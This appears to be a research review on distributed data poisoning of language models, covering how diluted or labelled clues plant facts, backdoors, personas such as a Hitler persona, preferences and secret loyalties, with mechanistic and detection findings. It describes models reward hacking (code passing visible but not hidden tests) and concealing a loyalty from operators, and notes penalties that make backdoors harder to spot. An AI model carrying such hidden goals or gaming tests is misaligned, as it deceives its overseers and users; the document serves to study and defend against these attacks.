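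| Total flips | Share from the 0.8 coin | Extra heads | Standard deviation of the number of heads without a poison | Average evidence (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 14 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 46 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 100 | 145 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 458 | 0.024 |

In the last row, even an ideal statistician could hardly tell that anyone had added the biased flips. An ideal learner with no way to group those flips could hardly detect them either, so dilution can protect a poison from detection but also make it useless. Real models don't learn like ideal statisticians, so we need experiments to find out how they respond to dilution.

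The ε² rule requires ε to be small and the likelihood ratios to be bounded, meaning that no document is vastly more likely to appear among the pieces than in ordinary text. (A finite χ² is enough.) The rule fails if some pieces contain a feature that never occurs in ordinary text. A single sighting would then prove that the corpus is poisoned, and the number of sightings would not fall as the corpus grew.

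Cai and Wu analyse less extreme exceptions, in which a few observations carry a signal amid random noise. Even if the number of these observations grows more slowly than √N, a detector can find them reliably in large samples if the signal's strength grows quickly enough with the logarithm of N. Most tests based on averages fail in these cases. Higher criticism, a method that looks for a surplus of extreme values, reaches the theoretical limit even when the number of observations carrying the signal and the signal's strength are unknown. This suggests that a defender could find a poison that leaves the corpus average almost unchanged by searching for rare features that appear more often than expected.

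### Why a shared label helps both sides

The ε² penalty arises because nobody knows which documents belong together. A shared label removes this penalty. If every piece mentions "City 50337" and no other document does, the pieces make up 100% of the documents with that label. The evidence in this group is k × KL(P‖Q), however large the rest of the corpus is. In the coin example, labeling the 1,000 biased flips would raise the evidence from 0.024 nats (last row) to 26 nats (first row).

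A model can use the label during training because it appears with every relevant clue. *Connecting the Dots* suggests that the label may also indicate what sort of fact the model has to learn. A defender can also collect every document that contains the label and examine them together.

However, the defender does not know the label in advance, and a search through millions of names will turn up some odd patterns by chance. Turing worked through a similar problem, in which a codebreaker sees that three messages in an unfamiliar cipher all have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th, and wants to know whether this is a rule. Turing guessed that the prior chance of such a rule was only about 1 in 5 million. But a random message has those letters in those places once in 676 times, so three messages multiply the odds by 676³, or about 309 million, which makes them about 60 to 1 in favour of a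 rule.

The three messages supply about 19.5 nats of evidence, more than the 15.4 or so needed to offset the low prior chance. A defender who searches a million equally plausible labels similarly needs about 14 nats to make up for the size of the search. The evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels, while the evidence available grows in proportion to the number of labelled pieces. Having many possible labels to choose from therefore gives an attacker limited protection.

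The defender still has to decide what to measure, because a group of documents can differ from ordinary text in many ways, whereas a coin has a single bias. An unusual feature may also have an innocent explanation. Turing warned that the calculation covered only two possibilities, a fixed rule or pure chance. The letters VG could instead stand for a common pair such as TH. Similarly, documents that share a strange name and lean in one direction might come from a fan club, so the pattern alone would not show that someone had planted them.

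The label may also be a name that many innocent documents use. If m documents contain the name and k of them are pieces, the evidence within that group is roughly k²χ²/(2m) when k/m is small. A common name makes the pieces harder for a defender to find, but it also gives an ideal learner less evidence about the latent fact.

A label can be a format instead of a name, as in the *Mixture of Functions* task. A defender who grouped documents only by the names they contained would miss such a label.

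## What changes inside a model that has made the inference?

A language model that has inferred where City 50337 lies stores the answer in its weights, mixed in with everything else it has learned. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the stored answer in Gemma 3 12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. They fine-tuned it on the *Locations* and *Functions* tasks and on two tasks from Betley and colleagues, one about risky and safe choices and one in which a trigger switches on the risky choices. In many cases, fine-tuning did little more than add a single steering vector.

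### LoRA and steering vectors

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Each layer contains an MLP block, which handles each token separately. The block's last step multiplies a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W.

Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

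output = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, so LoRA trains r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. The rank r is small, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Wang and colleagues used r = 64 and α = 32 and applied LoRA only to MLP blocks.

A steering vector v is simpler still:

output = Wx + v

This addition is the same for every x, whereas LoRA's depends on x, so LoRA could in principle push the model one way in a question about cities and another way in a recipe. At rank 64, the push can take any direction within a 64-dimensional space. Wang and colleagues measured how much of this possible variation occurred in the trained model.

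### One direction for every token

The researchers trained LoRA on a single layer at a time and studied the layer that worked best for each task. This was layer 22 for risk preference, layer 2 for the function 3x + 2 and layer 15 for Tokyo as the hidden city. They then gave the model a training example and an unrelated paragraph about Admiral Nelson, and recorded the vector LoRA added at each of the last 20 tokens of both passages. This gave 40 vectors per task, which form 780 pairs.

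Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors: it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Its absolute value was close to 1 for nearly all the pairs. The adjustment produced by training on distances to Tokyo lay along almost the same line even in a paragraph about Nelson.

Cosine similarity ignores length, and the absolute value ignores sign, so this shows that the LoRA additions lie along a shared line, but not that they always have the same length and direction. To test whether adding a constant vector would be enough, the researchers extracted one vector from the LoRA additions, fixed its length and added it to the original model. On *Functions*, the extracted vectors matched LoRA in the early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well.

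The researchers also trained steering vectors from scratch, without LoRA. These matched or outperformed LoRA on the three tasks without a trigger. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. A single vector added at the name was therefore enough for the model to describe a function after training only on examples of its inputs and outputs.

These successes come from a restricted kind of fine-tuning, on layers chosen because they gave good results. When Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on all layers, the model learned the risk preference but almost completely failed the *Functions* and *Locations* tests. They suspect it overfitted to the training examples. An attacker can't choose which layers a developer trains, so this failure is at least as relevant to poisoning as the successes are.

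In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on other models and behaviours. They trained models to make risky choices, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model must get someone to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. They then asked each model about its own behaviour. The table gives the share of answers that described it correctly.

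| Trained behaviour | LoRA, all layers, rank 32 | LoRA, one layer, rank 1 | Vector extracted from LoRA | Vector trained directly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

At rank 1, B is a single column, so LoRA can only push a layer's output along one line. In the experiment, this was nearly enough, and a constant push did about as well. The game, the most complicated behaviour, lost the most when the researchers moved from all layers to one.

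Bozoukov and colleagues also compared the vectors for risk and for insecure code within one model and found them close to perpendicular. Applying either vector to the other task produced correct self-descriptions only 10 to 22% of the time. Each trait seems to have its own direction, so a defender could not catch every planted trait by monitoring a single direction.

### The familiar-concept hypothesis

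Wang and colleagues offer what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis" about why such a small change has wide effects. The base model already represents the concept behind the training data, and other parts of the model use that representation for many purposes. Training finds a vector that pushes the activations towards that concept. A model pushed towards "Tokyo" whenever it reads a code name doesn't need to learn what people eat in Tokyo, because it learned that in pretraining.

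If this is right, familiar concepts should be easier to plant than new ones. Clues that point to caution, or to a well-known city, only have to move the model towards a concept it learned in pretraining, and the consequences follow without further training. If the concept were an invented ideology with no counterpart in the pretraining data, the model would have to learn the consequences from the clues too. Wang and colleagues did not test this prediction, which would require comparing familiar and invented concepts with equally good clues.

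Their most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from the logit lens, a method that lists the words a vector makes more likely. For the model trained to make safe choices, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada and Russian, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The training data never labelled an option as safe, so the vector seems to represent a general idea of caution across languages. For Tokyo, however, the same method gave only meaningless fragments.

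Studies of how models learn openly stated facts also support this claim, but only indirectly, because the claim is about inferred facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models fit examples containing unknown facts substantially more slowly than examples containing known ones. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found a similar pattern for terms and their identifiers. The model learned faster where it already had a weak association between the two. It stopped improving on those terms by the tenth pass through the data but was still learning unknown terms through the twentieth.

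The strongest evidence that a concept's existing representation matters comes from subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured the average shift in a teacher model's activations caused by a system prompt, such as one about loving cats. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's number sequences shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the preference no longer transferred.

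They then tried 16 animals. For each, they tested whether adding the teacher's vector to an untrained model made it prefer the animal, and whether a student acquired the preference from numbers. The two results had a correlation of 0.75. With raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector didn't change the model's preferences, and the students didn't acquire the preference. With peacocks, the vector worked, but the student needed ten passes through the data instead of two to acquire the preference. Since raccoons are well known, an animal must be "familiar" in a stronger sense, which is that the model has a direction for it strong enough to change its answers.

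Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors. The students learned these vectors too but acquired no recognisable trait, so training can install a meaningless direction. This limits the idea that training works by finding existing concepts, but it supports the view that a planted direction usefully changes behaviour only when the model already connects it to something.

The parallel with distributed poisons is limited, because the student copies a vector that the teacher already has and infers nothing from clues. The copying also depends on how similar the two models are. A student identical to the teacher named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2% before training, while students of other sizes from the same family gained at most 0.7 percentage points. Clues with meaning should not depend on this similarity, since each model can connect them to its own representation of the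 concept, and researchers have obtained inductive out-of-context reasoning in GPT, Llama and Gemma models.

A concept can also be new as a whole but made of familiar parts. *Subliminal Steering* reports transfer of whole phrases, such as the false claim that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple, for which models probably had no ready-made concept. The students' probability of producing such phrases rose consistently but stayed low. Models in *Connecting the Dots* also learned a function as unusual as x + 883. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible as a claim that new ideas are harder to plant than as a rule that they can't be planted.

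### Different vectors with the same effect

If training finds the model's existing representation of London, the learned vector should resemble the difference between the model's representations of "London" and the code name. Wang and colleagues computed this "naive" vector for cities and functions. In early layers, it worked well on the test questions but had very low cosine similarity with the learned vector. In *Functions*, a learned vector was no closer to the naive vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Learned vectors from training runs that differed only in random seed also had little in common.

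So there is no single "London direction" that training reliably recovers, and several quite different vectors can do the same job. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, offer mathematics that may help to explain this. They trained a student vector to match a known teacher vector by learning from number sequences. Some directions in activation space strongly affect the model's predictions on the training data, while others barely affect them. If λ measures that sensitivity and η is the size of each training step, the share of the teacher's component recovered after k steps is approximately

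1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

The student quickly recovers the teacher's component along directions with a large λ, but hardly moves along those with a λ near zero. When trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities for just 500 sequences, the student recovered 99% of the component in the most sensitive group of directions after 10,000 steps, and 77% in the least sensitive group. When it saw only the tokens the teacher had chosen, as in ordinary training, it stayed well short of the teacher's vector even with tens of thousands of sequences, because further training also amplified the random noise in those choices.

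Wang and colleagues started each vector from random values. By the same reasoning, training would correct the directions that matter for the clues and leave much of the random start unchanged elsewhere, so different seeds would produce different vectors. The low similarities would then be weaker evidence against the hypothesis. However, Chen and colleagues did not study cities or functions, and their account doesn't show that the part the vectors share is the concept itself.

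A vector can also work without representing a concept. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improved a model's reasoning, and the vectors achieved a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. The vector in the last layer worked mostly by making the answer more likely to begin with a word such as "To" or "Step". So if one vector reproduces a behaviour, that is weak evidence about what the vector represents.

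### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

A constant vector can produce a backdoor, which acts only when a trigger is present. Wang and colleagues trained a vector on the risk task with a trigger, then added the vector at the last token of every prompt. On new examples of the same kind, the model almost always made risky choices with the trigger and safe ones without it. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that this token picks up information from the trigger if there is one. When they restored the original attention queries, the trigger stopped working.

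Gemma had learned the behaviour but not the wider fact that it had a backdoor. It did worse on questions about the backdoor than it had before training. LoRA failed in the same way, so we can't tell from this result whether the steering vector was too simple for the inference or Gemma couldn't make it by any method.

Some evidence suggests that inferred backdoors work differently inside the model from ordinary ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identifies internal features that several kinds of backdoor share, including backdoors for harmful compliance, refusal and password-gated behaviour. These features seem to switch the model into whatever mode the attacker specified. They did not capture the "inductive backdoors" of Betley and colleagues, in which a model learns a broad association that extends beyond the triggers in its training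 data. A detector built on the shared features could therefore miss inductive backdoors.

### When the training set holds more than clues

In the Nelson test, the model received the Tokyo push even where it was of no use. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found similar traces in 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent that could see the differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

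Their explanation is overfitting. If every training document concerns the same concept, the model can reduce its loss by always favouring that concept, and nothing in the data penalises this. When they tested the explanation by removing the push towards the concept, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

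Adding just one ordinary document to the fine-tuning data for every ten narrow ones substantially weakened the traces. With two ordinary documents for each narrow one, steering with the differences had almost no more effect than the baseline. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well when ordinary text was added, but this trade-off was much smaller in two other models.

The constant push therefore probably results from training on clues alone, and a model trained on diluted poison might show little of it. Such a model would have to learn when to apply the push. A code name makes that easy because the vector can act only at the name's tokens, but a trait with no label has no such obvious place for the vector to act.

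The outcome may also depend on when in training a model meets the clues. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the *Functions* and *Locations* fine-tuning on successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with published intermediate versions. The ability to name the function or the city came and went between checkpoints, though scores on common benchmarks stayed steady. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the representations the inference relies on break and recover during pretraining. This would fit the familiar-concept hypothesis well, but they inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not examine the representations. If the conjecture is right, an attacker's clues could succeed on one version of a model and fail on the next.

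## Can a character be assembled from harmless facts?

A persona is a consistent character, with its own beliefs and manner, that a model takes on in its answers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how models learn patterns of behaviour along with facts, and can start to act like particular types of people, some of them careless or misleading. To plant a persona through distributed poisoning, an attacker would need facts that are each harmless but together fit only that character. Researchers have done this with a notorious historical figure. The evidence that it works for a historical era is weaker, and nobody in the studies below tried it with an invented character.

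### How common traits single out one person

Suppose that one person in five grew up on a farm, one in five plays an instrument, and so on for ten facts. Suppose also that the facts are independent, so that knowing one of them doesn't help to guess the others. The share of people who fit all ten is

(1/5)¹⁰ = 1/9,765,625

or about one in ten million. In the terms used earlier, each fact supplies ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats of evidence, and the ten together supply about 16. A reviewer who sees one of these facts learns something that is true of a fifth of humanity.

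Among 8 billion people, about 820 would still fit all ten facts. But a model can only imitate people described in its training data, and there are far fewer of them. If the data described 100,000 people in enough detail for the model to imitate them, the expected number who fit all ten facts by coincidence would be about 0.01. With eight facts, it would still be only about 0.26.

Real traits are rarely independent. Someone who grew up on a farm is more likely to have ridden a horse, so a second fact about horses narrows the candidates by less than a factor of five. A model may also mistake an obscure person for a famous one with a similar life, much as models in *Connecting the Dots* mistook Ankara for Istanbul despite accurate clues.

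### From recognising a figure to answering as that figure

A model trains on thousands of biographies in pretraining without adopting their subjects' personas. Identifying the person a set of facts describes is therefore not enough to change how the model behaves. In the persona experiments, each training example pairs a personal question with the first-person answer the figure would have given, and the model learns to give that answer.

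The model can fit such examples in two ways. It can learn each answer separately, or it can become more inclined to speak as the figure, which makes all the answers more likely at once. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, treat this as a Bayesian choice between "narrow patches" and a broad concept, where the broad concept has the advantage of explaining more varied evidence. In its simplest form, the account is

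ln [p(figure) / p(assistant)] = b + wk

Here k is the number of facts, w is the average evidence from each, and b is the model's initial leaning, which is strongly negative because the model normally answers as an assistant. As k grows, the probability of answering as the figure stays near zero, climbs steeply around k = −b/w and then levels off. If each fact multiplied the odds by five and the probability reached one half at six facts, the starting odds would have been 1 to 15,625.

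Once the model speaks as the figure, it can draw on everything it learned about that person in pretraining, including opinions that the attacker's biographical examples never mention.

### A dictator from his biography

Betley and colleagues tested this in December 2025, using biographical facts about Adolf Hitler. As Berczi and colleagues describe the result, a model fine-tuned on a few harmless questions and answers, none of which identifies Hitler by itself, can adopt his persona on unrelated subjects and sometimes give harmful answers.

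Berczi and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts. When asked about its identity, the model answered as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% after five.

They also put the facts in the prompts of models they had not fine-tuned. Llama 3.3 70B switched persona at around six facts and answered as Hitler nearly every time by fifteen. GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90%, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most resistant of the models they compared with Llama. The facts covered things like birthplace and daily habits and included no political or ethical statements. Even so, Llama's average score for harmless, well-intentioned answers fell from about 91 to about 74 out of 100 on 38 questions about daily life, science, ethics and AI. It fell further on a shorter set of five questions, since many of the 38 give the persona little chance to appear.

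A reader who tried something similar found that Llama often recognised the exercise. It replied that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone, or it described that person's likely views without adopting the persona. The researchers agreed that a persona induced by the prompt is largely role-play, but their early experiments suggested that fine-tuning makes the model adopt the persona more fully. The fine-tuning results are therefore the ones relevant to poisoning, while the prompt results mainly show which figures a model can recognise from clues.

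The persona became harder to remove with more training. Filling the prompt with ordinary assistant answers that contradicted it recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five. The researchers also trained a version that adopted the persona only when a trigger was present. Contradicting answers that carried the trigger cut the persona's rate from 60% to zero. Contradicting answers without the trigger did not remove the persona, and its rate rose to 72%. That rise may be chance if, as in the main tests, each figure is based on 100 answers to five questions.

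### A century from its bird names

The nineteenth-century persona that Betley and colleagues produced with outdated bird names is not based on a specific person. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that the bird names had a broad effect in GPT-4.1, a much weaker one in an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In the paper's own version of the experiment, training only on the poisoned examples also produced a small effect.

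Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 bird names in a prompt, and the names completely failed to produce the intended trait. Two other datasets from the same work, about German cities and Israeli dishes, also failed. Facts about Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt partly worked, and 40 to 60% of answers related to a president once the prompt held 32 facts. Fiction also worked. GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44% of the time after a single example pointing to the villainous version of the Terminator, the robot from the film series. The rate levelled off at 70 to 79% with more examples.

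Berczi and colleagues conclude that the prompt method needs a coherent persona that is well represented in the pretraining data, which fits the familiar-concept hypothesis. Their Bayesian account suggests another reason the bird names failed. A person's birthplace, tastes and habits have little in common except the person, so the persona explains them far better than any simpler rule. A simpler rule, that the model should use old bird names, explains a list of such names, so ninety of them may be weaker evidence of a persona than ninety facts about a life.

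The success with GPT-4.1 shows that fine-tuning can sometimes make a model answer as if from an earlier era anyway. Small models may still be vulnerable to such effects, even though the attempt with Qwen3-8B failed. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) included answering as if from the nineteenth century in their target behaviours. They used a model of only 1.7 billion parameters to search for datasets with hidden side effects, and many of the resulting 6,575 datasets also worked on other models.

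### A preference from choices

In *Tell me about yourself*, which Betley and colleagues published in January 2025, a model described itself as "risk-loving" after training only on choices. A single risky choice is unremarkable, since cautious people sometimes gamble too. The preference shows across many choices, so this experiment is closer to distributed poisoning than the related one on insecure code, where each example contains a security flaw.

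Bozoukov and colleagues, whose replications on open models appeared earlier, asked the models for a one-word preference between risk and safety, a score from 0 to 100, and a guess about how they had been fine-tuned. When the researchers removed any part of the risk vector that it shared with the insecure-code vector, 92 to 100% of the self-descriptions were still correct. They suggest that a model may acquire separate self-descriptions for separate contexts, without any unified awareness of itself.

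*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the original result as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. But training might simply push a model towards the concept of risk, which could affect both its choices and the words it uses about itself without the model inspecting anything. This simpler explanation works less well for an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which the same paper describes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes of the options. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own decisions, which a general push towards one concept would not explain. Further training improved the reports.

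Under either explanation, a defender can find a trait that document-by-document review missed by asking the model about itself. The method is less useful for backdoors, since Gemma learned to prefer risk when a trigger was present but got no better at answering questions about the trigger.

### How far a trait spreads across subjects

Two further studies from 2026 measured where a trait appears after training. They show what might happen after a successful attack, but not that clues can plant a trait, because their training examples displayed the trait openly.

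In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on one subject and tested them on others. To produce an "unsafe" persona, they trained on dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, then asked about cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social problems. To produce a sycophantic persona, they trained on answers that agreed with whatever the user said about law or medicine. They used a second model to measure what share of the answers showed the persona.

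If p_in is that share on the training subject and p_out is the share on another subject, the two approximately satisfied

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The slope β measures how much the trait on one subject changes with the trait on the other. For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9).

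The line was less accurate for a model left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo 3. When it learned unsafe sports advice, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

Common training settings mostly moved a model along its line. A lower learning rate or fewer training steps reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the trait. Changing the LoRA rank or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) altered the slope by at most 0.13 in the model examined most closely.

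The choice of layers made more difference. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. If both lines had α = 0, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 64% of the time after late-layer training and 74% after early-layer training. At 16% unsafe medical advice, the figures would be 36% after late-layer training and 26% after early-layer training. This is why the researchers claim a benefit only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

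Sycophancy was an exception, appearing about as often on other subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers were trained. The cause of the layer effect is unclear, because adding steering vectors at different depths did not reproduce it.

These lines are hard to apply directly to a distributed poison. Mukherjee and colleagues start from how often the model shows the trait on the training subject, but a set of biographical facts has no unsafe answers to count. A developer could perhaps instead measure how often the model claims to be the figure. In the experiments by Berczi and colleagues, this rate rose with the harm on unrelated questions, though nobody has fitted a line to that relationship.

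*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that models gave less harmful answers to test prompts that were further from the average training prompt, as measured in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 settings. A developer who suspects a biographical poison should therefore test personal questions, because those most resemble the clues, as well as questions about ethics or politics.

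### How far a trait spreads across contexts

A trait may also stay within the context in which the model learned it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when no system prompt specifies another, which influences all its other personas. Training that changes the default persona should then affect the model in every context, while training under a prompt that evokes a very different character should have a more local effect.

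They tested this on 120 fine-tuned models, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two base models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and "reward hacking", which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. For each model, they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

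leaving out any prompt that asked for the behaviour. Before fine-tuning, they had also measured how far each system prompt moved the base model's activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved them, the more narrowly the behaviour generalised. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance to see whether the spread would change too. They prompted a model to be a playful mentor and trained it to answer 8,000 web texts as it would without that prompt. When they then taught it reward hacking under the mentor prompt, narrowness was −0.1 percentage points, compared with 18.5 without that earlier training. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour they tried. Earlier training on an unrelated behaviour could have a similar effect. When they first trained a model on goblins with no system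 prompt, the narrowness of flattery fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

If this account is right, poison in ordinary fine-tuning data can easily affect the model's behavior under other prompts, because such data often comes with a generic system prompt or none. When the researchers taught Qwen3-4B reward hacking under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it hacked 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under the others. Adding a penalty for changing the model's default answers cut the rate under other prompts to 10.7%, but the rate under the training prompt rose to 74.2%.

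The penalty therefore confined the trait without removing it. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, where the model discovered the hack on its own, the same kind of penalty cut hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt. The researchers suggest that the penalty worked better here because nothing in the training data demonstrated the hack. The penalty could also help an attacker who has planted a backdoor, by making the backdoor harder to notice. With four types of trigger, it reduced bad behaviour when the trigger was absent but left it about as common when the trigger was present.

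Zhao and colleagues studied only contexts set by a system prompt. They present distance as a guide to which contexts will spread a behaviour more, but do not claim that it predicts the exact amount.

### Which traits come apart into harmless pieces

A trait is easiest to split across documents when it has many ordinary consequences that each reveal little. A famous person's life consists largely of such details, and a taste for risk can appear as a long series of defensible choices. A habit of writing insecure code is harder to split because every example contains the flaw. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tunes models as historical figures and as typical people of an era, using 300 in-character answers per persona. Such answers pose a similar problem because a single one can state the opinion that an attacker would want to hide.

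If the familiar-concept hypothesis is right, the facts must also point to a concept the model has already learned. An attacker who invented a person would also have to supply that person's views, and the documents containing those views might not look harmless.

Finally, something has to connect the facts to the model's own behaviour. The Hitler experiment does this openly with first-person answers, so a reviewer might wonder why an assistant is describing its childhood. Ordinary web pages about the same person would look less strange, but these experiments do not show that such pages would change how a model answers.

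A plan with several steps would be even harder. The model would have to infer each step, put the steps in order and recognise when to act on them, and the models in *Connecting the Dots* already did poorly at combining two inferred functions. The closest success is Bozoukov and colleagues' word game, in which a model steers a conversation over several turns, but that model was shown how to play during training.

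| Target | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known figure | Planted | Berczi and colleagues planted a Hitler persona in GPT-4.1 with 90 facts. Presidents worked only partly, and only in prompts. |
| Era | Planted in one model, weak or absent in others | Bird names gave GPT-4.1 a broad nineteenth-century persona, but had no significant effect on Qwen3-8B, according to *Homeopathic Learning*. They failed in prompts. |
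| Broad attitude | Planted | Models became risk-seeking after training on choices alone. *Phantom Transfer* planted favourable sentiment, but through subliminal learning, without meaningful clues. |
| New character | Untested from clues | The fictional chatbots in *Out-of-Context Abduction* came with open descriptions, and GPT-4o clearly recognised only one of the three from its behaviour. |
| Multi-step plan | Untested from clues | Models learned a conversational strategy from demonstrations, but combined inferred functions poorly. |

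## Can an allegiance be planted the same way?

An allegiance, unlike a Hitler persona, is a disposition to favour a particular person, group or state, and an attacker who planted one would normally want to hide it. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) call a hidden allegiance a secret loyalty, and define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", when nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users.

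The principal could be a foreign government, a company or an executive at an AI developer. Kwon and colleagues take the threat seriously because AI systems already support military targeting, write and review large amounts of software, and increasingly help develop their own successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers the extreme case, in which someone uses data poisoning to give advanced AI systems a secret loyalty and then seizes power with their help. One of the three attacks it lists as most worrying plants a loyalty that needs no password, so the model pursues its hidden goal all the time.

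Most loyalties would be narrower than that. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues' summary of their paper, describes two ways a loyalty can be narrow or broad. It may activate only on a particular signal, or the model may look for opportunities to help the principal in every conversation. The model may also be limited to one fixed action, or it may judge for itself what would help the principal most.

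They give xAI's Grok 4 as an example of what such behaviour might look like in practice. In July 2025, the model was found to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, Grok inferred from facts about itself that it should defer to Musk, without a training document telling it to. But this interpretation relies on xAI's own explanation, and nobody has shown that an attacker could produce the same behaviour on purpose.

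To have a broad loyalty, a model must hold a favourable view of the principal, recognise occasions to help, act on them, and conceal what it is doing. Data that produces the favourable view may not produce the other three, just as many people favour a president without ever doing anything to help him.

### A favourable view

*Phantom Transfer* provides the best evidence that harmless-looking data can give a model a favourable view of a chosen target. The experiment imitates a developer who fine-tunes a model on 52,000 instructions and answers to make it more concise. Another model, told to favour the target, wrote the answers, and the researchers discarded any in which their filters detected a reference to the target or sympathy for it.

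The researchers arbitrarily chose Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom as targets, to show that the attack works on different subjects. The student models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma-3-12B and the open model OLMo-2-13B. After training, the researchers asked each student to name its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country, using 50 wordings of the question. The attack success rate is the share of answers that named the target. Students trained on comparable clean data named the target at most 2% of the time.

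The table gives success rates for poisoned data. In each cell, the left figure is for answers written by Gemma-3 and the right figure is for answers written by GPT-4.1.

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Catholicism | 80% / 96% | 66% / 20% | 62% / 10% | 42% / 40% |
| Reagan | 84% / 92% | 76% / 42% | 92% / 34% | 74% / 68% |
| Stalin | 16% / 2% | 65% / 0% | 18% / 0% | 2% / 2% |
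| United Kingdom | 44% / 90% | 46% / 62% | 34% / 10% | 10% / 28% |

The preference passes between model families. Gemma-3's answers had an average success rate of 56% on GPT-4.1 and 52% on Gemma-3 itself. This transfer is much stronger than in the earlier experiments with number sequences, where transfer between unrelated models was usually tiny. Transfer may still work better between related models, since GPT-4.1's answers had an average success rate of 70% on GPT-4.1 but only 14% on Gemma-3.

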